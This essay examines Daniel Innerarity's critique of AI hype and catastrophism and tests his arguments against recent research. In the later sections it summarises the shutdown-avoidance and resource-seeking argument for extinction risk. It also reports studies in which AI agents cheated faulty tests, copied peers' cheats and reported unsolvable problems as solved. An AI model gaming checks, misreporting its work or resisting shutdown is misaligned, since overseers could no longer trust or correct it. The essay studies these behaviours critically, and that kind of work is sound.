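# Daniel Innerarity's rejection of both AI hype and AI catastrophism

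## Who is Daniel Innerarity, and what does he reject?

Daniel Innerarity, born in Bilbao in 1959, is a Spanish political philosopher who studies democracy and how it copes with complexity and uncertainty. Much of his recent work is about artificial intelligence. He thinks that people who hope AI will repair politics and people who fear it will end politics, or humanity, share the same exaggerated view of what AI can do.

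Daniel Innerarity is a professor of political and social philosophy, a researcher at the University of the Basque Country for Ikerbasque (the Basque science foundation) and director of the Institute for Democratic Governance. He has also held a chair on AI and democracy at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence. The EUI lists the chair as running from 2021 to 2025, with funding from the Spanish government and the European Union's NextGenerationEU fund. Sources differ on whether he still holds it. Eguzki Urteaga, a colleague at the Basque university, described him as holding the chair in a January 2026 review of Innerarity's AI book. A July 2026 biography on the urbanism site Public Space lists him as a Senior Fellow at the EUI and doesn't mention the chair. The biography is probably current, since it fits the funding dates.

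Innerarity is an academic and public figure in Spain. He writes regular columns for *El País* and *La Vanguardia*, and won the National Prize for Literature in 2003 and the National Research Prize in Humanities in 2022. Before he turned to AI, he published a theory of "complex democracy" in 2019 and a book on the "society of not-knowing" in 2022, according to the book list in Revista IDEES. He already saw democracy as the way people decide when nobody can prove which decision is right, and he applied that view to AI.

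### The hopes and the fears

The first thing Innerarity rejects is AI hype, or inflated expectations of what AI will do. The version that interests him most is political. He uses "algorithmic governance" to mean public decision-making that is done by automated systems or relies largely on them. Some of this already happens, for instance when software assesses benefit claims. A more ambitious idea is what he calls a "democracy of recommendations". Just as Amazon infers what customers will want to buy from their past behaviour, a government could in principle infer what citizens want from politics from their digital traces, and deliver it without parties, debates or ballots. Innerarity regards this as a poor substitute for democracy, because what people want politically depends on what they say they want after some reflection.

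AI catastrophism is the expectation that AI will overpower, replace or destroy humanity. The term is used by critics, and the people they apply it to usually speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many of their scenarios involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field and that people might be unable to stop if its goals differed from theirs. The label annoys them partly because someone can think such an outcome fairly unlikely and still want governments to work on it now, as they work on pandemics.

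When Innerarity writes about fear of AI, he does not always mean this second fear. The order in which he wrote his texts helps distinguish the two.

### From a 2022 paper to a 2025 book

Innerarity set out the core of his position in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), a short paper for the journal *AI & Society*. The journal received it on 4 July 2022 and accepted it on 16 January 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, at the end of November, so he must have written most of the paper before chatbots made AI a popular subject. The paper's examples fit that timing: if-then decision trees, shopping recommendations, and a program that needs an enormous number of pictures to recognise a cat, whereas a child needs two.

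In this paper, Innerarity addresses both the hope and the fear that algorithms with better data and more computing power will one day take charge of politics. He calls the prospect "manifestly exaggerated" either way, because he thinks calculation cannot settle political questions. His argument does not involve human extinction.

Innerarity took up the larger fear, that artificial intelligence might defeat humankind, in response to an open letter of March 2023. Its signatories, who included scientists and technology entrepreneurs, asked for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Innerarity answered in April with *Moratoire artificiel* (2023), an essay in the French magazine *Esprit*. He opposed the pause, called the letter an exercise in alarmism about hypothetical risks, and placed it among the waves of great hope and apocalyptic fear that he traces back to the 1970s.

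So one position has come to cover two rather different fears, that machines will replace democratic government and that they will cause human extinction. An argument that machines are bad at politics bears directly on the first fear but much less on the second. Those who worry about extinction do not usually assume that an AI system would first gain power through elections, and a system could do enormous damage without being any good at politics.

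Innerarity then reused both texts in his long book, *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* ("A critical theory of artificial intelligence", 2025). A revised version of the *Esprit* essay forms the first part of the introduction. The last of the fourteen chapters follows the section headings of the *AI & Society* paper in the same order. Urteaga's (2026) review of the book summarizes that chapter in almost the same words as the paper's thesis, that there are things AI does not do because it is not able to. Although the book was published in 2025, its central argument is older than ChatGPT.

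Innerarity's small revisions to the essay make him sound a little less sure that the feared future is fiction, though he has not changed his mind about where attention should go. He cut the sentence about alarmism from the introduction, along with a remark that ChatGPT is less extraordinary than it looks. In their place, he writes that apocalyptic scenarios distract from the problems of an AI that is "still not general", and he contrasts these problems with a future that "could" break in.

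The book won the Eugenio Trías essay prize in November 2024, and Galaxia Gutenberg published it in March 2025. Galaxia Gutenberg runs the prize with a philosophy centre at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. According to America Reads Spanish's *Daniel Innerarity wins the Eugenio Trías essay prize for a book*, the jury praised the book for avoiding "catastrophic" positions.

### What makes it a critical theory

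Innerarity wrote most of the book while he held the Florence chair and finished it in November 2024 at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, where he sits on the council. He worked in Theodor Adorno's former office, and says in the acknowledgements that he often wondered what theory Adorno would have written if he had known today's AI.

The institute was the home of the Frankfurt School, the group of philosophers and social scientists who gave critical theory its name. Critical theory examines the social conditions and power relations behind things that people take for granted. Its classic target is ideology, meaning beliefs that make a particular social order look natural. Innerarity quotes Max Horkheimer, who led the institute in the 1930s, as saying that critical theory declares that "it need not be so".

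Innerarity thinks the ideology of the digital age consists more in thoughtlessness than in concealment by the powerful, which earlier critics of ideology tended to look for. In his view, people have stopped asking what kind of reasoning algorithms embody and whether there are other kinds. He thinks criticism should reveal both the power relations in a technology and the other forms it could take.

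This explains much of his impatience with both camps. He says that criticism presupposes a more open and contingent reality than the digital "euphorias and horrors" do. People who announce that AI will save us or destroy us talk as though the course were set, which is the kind of belief a critical theorist questions. The charge fits some people on either side, but it fits less well those who warn of extinction because they think people can still prevent it. The signatories who asked for a pause evidently thought that something could be done.

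### Digital hysteria

The book's conclusion opens with a part entitled "La histeria digital" (digital hysteria), Innerarity's name for a public mood that combines exaggerated hopes of digital technology with exaggerated panic about it. He explained it most plainly in an interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*. His interviewer, the political scientist Ana Sofía Cardenal, suggested that worries about algorithms and personal autonomy resemble older worries about radio and television. Innerarity replied that we have become hysterical subjects, with "wildly inflated expectations" and a panic "out of proportion to reality", and described his book as an anti-anxiety drug for digital subjects.

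He means the joke about the sedative fairly seriously. He says we can calibrate our expectations as well as our fears by thinking carefully about what intelligence, control, transparency and democracy are.

Innerarity attributes this mood to ignorance. In a passage of the conclusion that Urteaga quotes, he observes that nobody can yet assess AI's overall effects, so people fill the gap with expectations and fears. Some celebrate the final victory over prejudice and arbitrary decisions, while others lament a world in which humans have been sidelined and no longer decide anything. In the mission statement of his Florence chair, the EUI gives the same explanation more combatively, describing "technophilia and technophobia" as products of ignorance and of a shared belief that technology can replace politics.

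If nobody knows what the effects of AI will be, then nobody knows that the panic is out of proportion to them either. Ignorance alone would be a reason to suspend judgment, and it might even justify some precaution. To claim that people are exaggerating, Innerarity needs independent grounds for thinking that certain outcomes cannot happen. He believes that his argument about the nature of political decisions provides them. Calling the reaction "hysteria" does not, since the word describes how people feel and leaves open whether they have reason to feel it.

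### The dangers he accepts

Innerarity still sees dangers in AI. In both the *Esprit* essay and the book, he names four that are already present: discrimination, loss of control, precarious work and disinformation. He adds in the book that they are serious enough to make a pause seem advisable at first, though he then argues against pausing. He writes that AI can cause problems that need attention without surpassing us.

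"Loss of control" is an ambiguous item on that list, because people who work on existential risk use the same phrase for AI systems that escape human direction altogether. Innerarity does not define it there, but from the rest of the introduction he seems to mean something more gradual. He says the basic problem of AI is that people hand over more and more decisions to it, until it is no longer clear who decides and who is responsible for the result. A democracy depends on a chain of responsibility that leads back to the voters, and systems that keep learning after their designers have finished with them make that chain harder to trace.

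Innerarity thinks that how societies govern these technologies will be decisive for democracy, and may destroy or strengthen it. The "epistemic impossibility" in the title of his 2023 paper means that AI could not take over politics by being better at it. He accepts that a takeover could still happen, because people may well entrust AI with political tasks for which it is not competent. The result would be a series of bad decisions on central questions.

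His favourite example comes from the Netherlands. He told UOC that an algorithm mistook an error by migrants with poor Dutch for fraud, and the benefits system rejected their application. A human official would have understood at once. He also thinks machines add a "radical opacity" to government, because a citizen could at least ask a bureaucrat for reasons, even if the bureaucrat refused to give any.

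In the same interview he calls the spread of algorithmic decision-making "unstoppable". This is surprising, because he also quotes "it need not be so" with approval. He probably believes that the spread is certain but its form is still open, which would make the two statements compatible. If so, he too thinks that part of the future is settled, and he disagrees with the prophets only about which part.

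He is much calmer about work. In an April 2025 interview for the magazine *Ethic*, he said we should speak of tasks rather than jobs, since machines will take over some of the tasks within each job (Silverio, 2025). If societies handle the change well, he thinks, there could be less work, less of it hard, and a fairer distribution of what remains. He expects conflict along the way and wants democratic debate to deal with it. He had made a similar argument in a lecture at the UN's economic commission for Latin America in Santiago de Chile, which Diario Digital reported in January 2024. He said that we overrate the intelligence of machines and underrate our own, and above all that we wrongly assume both are heading in the same direction.

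### His latest statements

In the *Ethic* interview, Innerarity told Silverio that Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel represent a "post-democratic" faith in technical solutions, which holds that democratic procedures are too slow for the world's major problems. He called technological accelerationism, the wish to push development ahead as fast as possible, a threat to the democratic tradition and said we must fight it. He thinks the contest between right and left has given way to one between haste and deliberation. Although he opposed a pause in AI research, he favors deliberation, at least in politics. He also rejected the idea of a gigantic battle between humans and machines, which he blames on science fiction.

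The UOC interview is Innerarity's most recent direct comment on the public mood about AI. The university published it in 2026, but it probably took place in 2025, since its introduction describes the March 2025 book as out "this year". The interview doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. The moratorium comes up only in a question from Cardenal, who assumes that one is unrealistic. Innerarity moves straight on to what he would prefer, which is explicit human intervention, including political intervention, throughout the life of an AI system. The introduction to the 2025 book is still the latest available statement of his reasoned view of extinction warnings and calls to slow down.

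He has since published *El futuro de la democracia* (May 2026), whose introduction is dated 15 September 2025. One of its ten parts deals with technology and democracy, and ends with a chapter called "La gente en la inteligencia artificial" ("People in artificial intelligence"). No chapter title refers to superintelligence, extinction or a pause in AI development.

Innerarity shows the same temperament in the early chapters, which are about democracy, where he warns against "the fascination of the worst". He says it is oddly soothing to explain everything as though the worst had already won, and that people who do so overestimate the powerful and convince themselves that they are helpless. He also remarks that people tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time. These passages are about strongmen and the state of democracy, not AI, but they suggest that his distrust of catastrophe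 is a general habit of mind that he has brought to AI along with his theory of democracy.

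## Why does he think the hopes and the fears rest on the same mistakes?

People who want AI to run politics and people who dread it both assume that it could do so with better data and more powerful computers. In his 2023 paper, Innerarity rejects that assumption. He thinks machines are unable to do the job, whether or not the law allows it, because politics sets a limit that technical progress will never remove. He describes this limit as epistemic, meaning that it concerns what anyone can know, and how.

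### The argument, step by step

Innerarity's paper is only five pages long and he doesn't number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Those who hope for an AI takeover of politics and those who fear one both think that it depends only on technical progress.
2. A decision is political, strictly speaking, when people have gathered the facts, argued and heard the experts, and still can't tell what they should do. They disagree about the ends, the facts are ambiguous and uncertain, and the whole situation is contingent, meaning that it could have been different.
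3. Algorithms solve problems that somebody has already defined and put into a form that a computer can calculate. They can't work out what the problem is, or ask whether it makes sense.
4. Better data and faster computers improve the answers to defined problems, but they don't turn an open question into a defined one.
5. So AI cannot take over politics by being better at it.
6. Both the hope and the fear require that it could, so both are exaggerated.

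Innerarity's argument depends mostly on his claim about what algorithms can't do. He supports it with the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to express in logic what happens when a machine acts, and found that they also had to spell out everything the action leaves unchanged, such as the color of the wall when the machine moves a cup. Philosophers later widened this into the question of how a machine could tell which facts matter in a new situation, and Innerarity uses this broader version. He argues that politics keeps producing situations nobody foresaw, and that a system that can't judge relevance outside its own domain won't be able to handle them.

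He says the inability belongs to the technology itself, "whatever its evolutionary state". That is a very strong claim, and he doesn't always keep to it. The title refers to impossibility, but he ends the abstract by saying that a takeover of political logic "does not seem likely". He later writes that no mechanism "currently" frees us from having to decide, though "currently" is an odd word for a limit that is supposed to hold at every stage of development.

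Innerarity thinks the same uncertainty explains why democracies exist. He sees pluralism and the right to criticise mainly as protection against error when no one can be sure of the answer. In the interview with UOC, he traces the idea to Spinoza, who thought people were unlikely to keep making the same mistakes unanimously.

### Hospitals or schools

To illustrate his point, suppose a regional government has 100 million euros to spend. Its analysts calculate that the money would buy either 2,000 extra years of healthy life, through better hospitals, or 5,000 more pupils who finish school. A program can choose between the two once someone specifies how many of those pupils a year of healthy life is worth. It will choose the hospitals if the number is above 2.5 and the schools if it is below.

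No hospital or school record contains that number. The analysts could estimate it from past budgets, but those reflect earlier governments' choices, and voters may have elected this one to choose differently. Innerarity makes the same complaint about shopping recommendations, which are based on our spontaneous purchases and may miss what we want in the long run. The forecasts could also be wrong. And someone in the debate will probably reject the question and say the region should raise taxes to pay for both.

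The example supports his account of politics but also exposes a gap in his argument. The finance minister doesn't know how many pupils a year of healthy life is worth either. If the question has no correct answer, a parliament can't answer it more accurately than a program can, so the claim that machines cannot calculate this doesn't by itself show that people do it better.

Innerarity fills the gap with two claims. The first is that human beings are unusually good at deciding in ambiguous situations with little information, because they evolved where information was scarce. The second is that a democratic decision gets its ultimate legitimacy from "popular authorization" rather than from its quality. The first claim depends on how good machines are, so evidence can count against it, while the second is a moral claim that would hold however good they became.

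### A takeover could still happen

Innerarity concedes that AI could still take over politics without being better at it. He calls this an "inappropriate substitution".

This concession weakens the hope more than the fear. If machines would govern badly, anyone who expected them to govern well is mistaken. But people who feared a takeover were often afraid that a system voters can't remove would make bad decisions on central questions. Innerarity's statement that hope and fear are equally exaggerated therefore applies only to the fear that machines will earn power by outperforming politicians. In the paper's abstract, he goes further and says that the fear of democracy disappearing at the hands of AI "is not realistic". This is hard to reconcile with his admission that a takeover "could happen factually".

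He could reply that the concession changes where the danger lies. On his account, the threat comes from people who are tired of politics and overrate what software can do, so the remedy is to understand politics better and delegate less. This reply is reasonable and useful to anyone choosing which decisions a government should automate, but it only identifies the danger more precisely and gives no reason to fear it less.

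### A rival and a fixed future

In the introduction to his 2025 book, Innerarity identifies two more mistakes that the camps share. One is the belief that machine intelligence is in a contest with human intelligence and might win. He says that the people who asked for a pause in AI training described a fictional world, partly because they thought machines could win. He believes that human intelligence is less threatened than those who fear "digital supremacism" suppose.

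His general reason for rejecting the contest is that a technology is always more than technology. It includes, he argues, the companies, officials and other people who shape it. He prefers to see digitalisation as a reflection of changes in society rather than as something that strikes society from outside. There is a good deal of truth in this, since people build every AI system, pay for its electricity and decide what it may access. But something that belongs to a society can still act against it, as armies have done in many coups.

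His own description of automation is also hard to reconcile with the mirror. He writes in the same introduction that automated political decisions go beyond the use of tools and involve, to some extent, "machines capable of deciding by themselves", with results that are not fully predictable. He sees a paradox here, because devices people invented to make the world calculable have made it unpredictable in a new way. He probably means that machines decide only what people have left to them. Even if that is true, people who hand over a decision can still get a result that none of them wanted.

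The other mistake is to treat the future as already fixed. Innerarity says that declaring a particular future inevitable is unscientific and stops people from taking concrete measures now. He sees some determinism even in the words "impact" and "disruption". His criticism applies to anyone who presents government by algorithm as the next stage of history, but to only some parts of the warnings about extinction.

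In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) criticise these warnings using the work of Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School. They define the argument they oppose as saying that an AI surpassing human intelligence is "possible, if not inevitable", and could lead to extinction "if not controlled". People who hold this view may well be determinists about whether such a system will arrive, but not about what happens next. Westerstrand and colleagues quote the best-known short version, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

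### What the extinction argument needs

The Center for AI Safety's statement is a single sentence and gives no reasons. The longer argument usually starts with systems that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. Developers instil those goals through training and can't fully check the result, so a system may end up pursuing something they didn't want. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after being switched off, so such a system would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. If it were good enough at planning, hacking and persuasion, people might be unable to regain control.

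This case doesn't require the system to have any view on hospitals and schools, so Innerarity's argument about political judgment barely applies to it.

If machines lacked common sense, as Innerarity believes, they would be less dangerous but not harmless. A system with no grasp of context would be bad at deceiving people or at coping when a plan went wrong. But in *Luciano Floridi* (Fontevecchia, 2026), an interview for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, the Italian philosopher Floridi says that AI is agency and not intelligence, because it acts and has effects without understanding anything. He is no catastrophist and thinks we shouldn't try to slow AI down, but if he is right, a system doesn't need understanding to do harm.

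Westerstrand and colleagues raise the more radical objection that the idea of building an intelligent machine assumes that matter alone explains intelligence. They argue that this is a conceptual confusion, like saying that a poem consists of ink. They may be right about consciousness and meaning, but the extinction argument depends only on a system that acts effectively.

### His picture of AI and the evidence of 2026

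In the 2023 paper, Innerarity pictures AI as a set of if-then rules applied to a world of zeros and ones. Even when algorithms work with probabilities, he says, they end up giving binary answers. This picture was already dated when he published it, because modern systems learn from examples and no programmer writes their rules. Innerarity himself notes in the 2025 book that learning systems work adaptively "and not according to preprogrammed rules". The point about zeros and ones is weaker still, because storing a poem as zeros and ones doesn't make it any less ambiguous.

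His comparison with the child who learns to recognise a cat is still partly right, since a model needs far more training data than a child does. Once trained, however, a model can often learn something new from a single example it is given. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains how such comparisons easily go wrong in either direction, using a distinction from cognitive science between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (how it shows on a given occasion). A child may fail a test because she misunderstood the wording, and a model may fail because of the format. The same work warns against dismissing a machine's ability because it didn't acquire it the way a human does.

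Innerarity considers common sense the fundamental difference between humans and machines. He told UOC that machines lack it and that "everything has to be spelled out for them". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, which tilted it against the machines. Even so, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

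The five models averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some models further down the list did far worse. Of the remaining errors, 73% were failures to see what was in a picture. So machines no longer lack everyday sense, but they apply it less dependably than people would expect from their successes elsewhere. In the Dutch benefits case, a current language model would probably recognise a form filled in by someone with poor Dutch, but an official would still have reason to worry about the times it didn't.

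Innerarity's claim about uncertainty has held up less well. He considers judging unclear situations from incomplete information a human strength, and forecasting world events requires it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

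In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true then and isn't now. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has the opposite interest, objects in *Not So Fast* that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. The objection is fair regardless of that interest, since a new school, for example, may take fifteen years to show its worth.

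Budgets also depend on conditional forecasts of what would happen if the government built the hospital wing and if it didn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats top forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. Innerarity can therefore still say that no one has shown machines to be as good as people at the predictions politicians most need, but he can't say that uncertainty in itself prevents machines from predicting well.

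Innerarity also says that algorithms are "unable to question whether something makes sense or is valid". But in a study of cheating, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found an AI model that questioned whether its task was valid. He gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to trick the test could pass it. The instructions forbade such tricks, so an honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report that the test was wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's successful cheat.

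*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models may recognise that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. Of the 13 models given its 52 standard problems, 11 solved at least 45, but the 13 differed in how well they rejected false premises. Innerarity located the weakness of machines in what they are able to question. These results suggest that it lies at least partly in what they do after questioning something, which is closer to what worries people about extinction.

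Vaid's main results are about conduct. Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. After they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, although neither the model nor the rule had changed. The agents needed no political wisdom to pursue a passing grade by means that their instructions ruled out. The experiments are a long way from a takeover, since every task was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat himself in most of them. Mishaps have also happened outside such experiments. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), relaying a report in *The Verge*, lists a false tip about a homicide that Claude gave to the Philadelphia police.

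Some of Vaid's findings fit Innerarity's view that AI is part of society. When the instructions said that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, with no teammate's cheat to copy. Among team agents whose record was also empty but whose instructions lacked that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the arrangements around them, which people can change. However, much of the influence passed from machine to machine, so the society that shapes an AI system may consist largely of other AI systems. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw the rejected work still cheated.

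This copying also lends some support to the argument Innerarity took from Spinoza. A parliament of AI agents that repeat one another's errors would lack the variety that makes unanimous mistakes unlikely. People also conform, so a human parliament's advantage is a matter of degree and depends on an opposition willing to object.

His claim about authorisation doesn't depend on any of these results. If asked how many pupils a year of healthy life is worth, a model in 2026 will give a figure with reasons. Those reasons may be as good as the minister's, but the model has no mandate from the people who will live with the choice, and better forecasts won't give it one. Innerarity allows for this in the paper when he says that even if automation could take control of the whole decision process, the legitimacy of decisions in a democracy would still rest on free political will.

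That is a good argument, but it differs from the one in his title. He presented the limit as "less normative than epistemological", yet the claim that best withstands the evidence is the normative one that machines should not settle such questions without authorisation, even if they can. That claim does not guarantee that they won't. It also has to persuade people who judge governments by results, and Innerarity told UOC he has been surprised to meet well-educated democrats who are beginning to find the Chinese model "not so bad after all". He thinks academics should make a more attractive case for democratic procedures, and that democracies must also deliver better results.

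## Why did he oppose the 2023 call to pause AI?

Most of Innerarity's case against the pause is practical and doesn't depend on his theory of political judgment. In *Moratoire artificiel* he argued that nobody could enforce a halt and that it might do more harm than good. He was right that the leading companies wouldn't stop in 2023, but several of his objections were to things the signatories hadn't asked for.

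### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange a pause quickly. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May.

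Training is the expensive stage in which developers build a model from data, before anyone uses it. The request covered only this stage, and only for the largest models. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the signatories said they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". They wanted researchers to concentrate on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

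During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. Developers would also help politicians speed up regulation. The signatories' proposals included new regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large stocks of computing power, certification, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with disruption, "especially to democracy".

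Innerarity could have accepted most of that list, since he ends his own essay by asking for more democratic debate, ethical control and regulation. He disagreed that a pause would help bring them about.

### Who would gain, and who would comply

Innerarity suspected that an "alliance of the losers" was behind the call, made up of companies that had fallen behind and wanted the leaders to wait for them. He also said that a pause would favour those who already had large language models. These suspicions are in tension, but both had some basis. A rival could have used the six-month pause to train a model as good as GPT-4, but no better, while OpenAI kept selling GPT-4.

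He found it striking that the first signatories included Elon Musk, who, he wrote, had dismantled the ethics committees in his own companies. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in the same year that he signed, so it was reasonable to suspect his motives. That suspicion is weaker as a criticism of the letter itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in the field, and the other signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign. Self-interested people can also support a sound proposal. The letter even contains a sentence that Innerarity could have written himself, that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

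His argument about compliance was stronger. He thought a binding global rule was unimaginable while states compete over technology, and he saw no reason for dominant companies to accept a pause voluntarily. The institute replied that the laboratories might want a pause but feel too much competitive pressure to take one alone. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

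Martínez (2023), a Spanish constitutional lawyer who also opposed the moratorium, gives a reason to doubt that comparison in *Could We Stop Breaking Things With AI?*, although he doesn't mention Asilomar. He points out that universities and their ethics committees played a fundamental role in biotechnology. In AI, industry produced 32 machine learning models in 2022, while universities produced three. A company with investors to satisfy has more to lose by stopping than a university biologist does.

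Still, Innerarity mentions one halt that did work, though he draws no conclusion from it. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. The block affected one product in one country and had nothing to do with training, but the authority acted at once and set conditions. OpenAI met them by changing its privacy information and controls, and the service was back within about a month.

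### What would have stopped

Innerarity feared that laboratories would keep training in secret, making a largely open field opaque. Verifying a pause was a real problem, and the signatories didn't explain how to do it. But the openness he wanted to protect had already gone. A week before the letter, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method. Oliver (2023), in *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, complained of GPT-4's "complete opacity", though she also criticised the letter. Innerarity nevertheless repeated his point about openness in the 2025 book.

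He also asked whether research or its application would have to stop, and in which fields. AI could save lives in medicine and help against climate change, he wrote, so it would be a grave mistake to interrupt research there. The signatories hadn't proposed to interrupt that research. The institute suggested setting the limit by the total computation in a training run, and a program that looks for tumours in scans needs far less than GPT-4 did. His better point was that basic research serves many fields at once. A general model larger than GPT-4 might have helped medical researchers too, and a pause would have delayed it.

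Innerarity said the fundamental problem with a moratorium was that leaving the models unimproved for a while might be no less risky than improving them.

Whether a six-month pause is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that AI brings a steady flow of benefits and that a catastrophe would wipe out a hundred years of them. Pausing for six months would mean losing half a year of benefits, so by this rough calculation the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. (Counting the harm of the catastrophe itself would lower the threshold further.) Someone will therefore oppose the pause if they put the total risk below that figure, or if they think the risk is high but six months would not reduce it. Innerarity doesn't give a probability, but he seems to doubt both that the risk is large enough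 and that the pause would reduce it.

### Why six months?

The cleverest of his objections is a question. If the threat is so serious, how can six months be enough to neutralise it?

The words "at least" are part of the answer. The institute also conceded in its FAQs that the governance it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and it hoped that a pause would channel the political will to start. But the signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once everyone could be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Nothing suggested that this would happen by September 2023. Read literally, their condition required a halt of unknown length, which they didn't ask for.

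Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone, noticed the same gap but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, a report for the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo*, Terrasa (2023) quotes him as saying that a pause is not enough and that we need to shut everything down.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers a less drastic solution by tying a pause to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a weapon. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The length of such a pause depends on what developers find and how soon they can fix it. The 2023 letter did not tie its pause to any such test, and Innerarity was right to find the proposed length arbitrary.

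### The red flag and the ship

Innerarity said the commotion reminded him of the Red Flag Act of 1865. This British law required someone with a red flag to walk in front of every vehicle, which could go no faster than the walker. He wrote that people took a few years to realise that humans could control vehicles without keeping them to walking pace.

Some of his details are wrong. Parliament passed the Act to deal with steam-powered road engines, since there were hardly any cars in 1865. The limits were four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, but he gives them as four kilometres an hour in the country and six in towns. Parliament took 31 years to exempt light vehicles from these rules.

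The story shows that the first rules for a new machine can look absurd later. It is a poor analogy for the pause, because the Act restricted the use of existing vehicles, whereas the signatories of 2023 did not seek to restrict the use of existing AI systems. Cars also became controllable through brakes, licences and speed limits, which often came only after many deaths. A society can learn this way if it survives its accidents, and people who fear extinction from AI doubt that society would get a second chance. Ulises Cortés, an AI researcher in Barcelona who signed the letter, used cars to argue the opposite case. He asked Terrasa to imagine that someone left a thousand uncertified cars around Madrid for anyone to drive without a licence.

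Innerarity also borrows an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must repair their ship on the high seas because they can't take it back to port. Neurath was criticising Descartes, who wanted to discard existing knowledge and start again from the foundations. Innerarity applies the image to technology, arguing that nobody can stop everything, draw up a perfect set of rules and begin afresh, so societies have to regulate AI while it develops.

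Neurath's ship is a good reply to anyone who wants a complete plan first. But sailors repairing a hole at sea may well slow down while they work, and the pause would have been similar, since companies would have kept running every system they had already built. The analogy is therefore compatible with a pause, and Innerarity needs a further argument to show that AI's problems can be fixed just as well without slowing its development.

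### The European law

Innerarity used the European Union's AI Act to show how things really get done. In 2023 he noted that the European Commission's proposal had been on the table for almost two years, and that member states would probably need two more after its adoption. He took this as a sign that the subject is complicated, not that legislators were irresponsible. In the book he says approval took four years.

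The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force a little over three years later, in August 2024. The bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to as late as December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, it proposed August 2028, so the last rules would apply more than seven years after the first draft.

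Innerarity was right that legislation is slow, and if anything too optimistic about it, but that slowness was one of the reasons for wanting a pause. ChatGPT appeared while the Europeans were still negotiating, and they had to add duties for general-purpose models because the Commission's draft had none. He concedes in both versions that a moratorium would let legislators act before research moved on. He answers only that things don't work that way, which is a prediction about politics and doesn't show that the pause was a bad idea.

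### What he changed, and what he gave the signatories credit for

Innerarity kept much of the essay unchanged in the book, including Neurath's ship, the alliance of the losers and the question about six months. He dropped the Red Flag Act, the passage on Musk and a comparison with chess and Go, where he had said that human defeats were no catastrophe. He added a complaint that the people who build AI had described an apocalypse as if technical success gave them authority about the future.

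In the book, Innerarity also discusses a moratorium as one of three possible responses to handing decisions over to machines, along with ethical codes and political criticism. He thinks a moratorium is too restrictive and ethics not restrictive enough.

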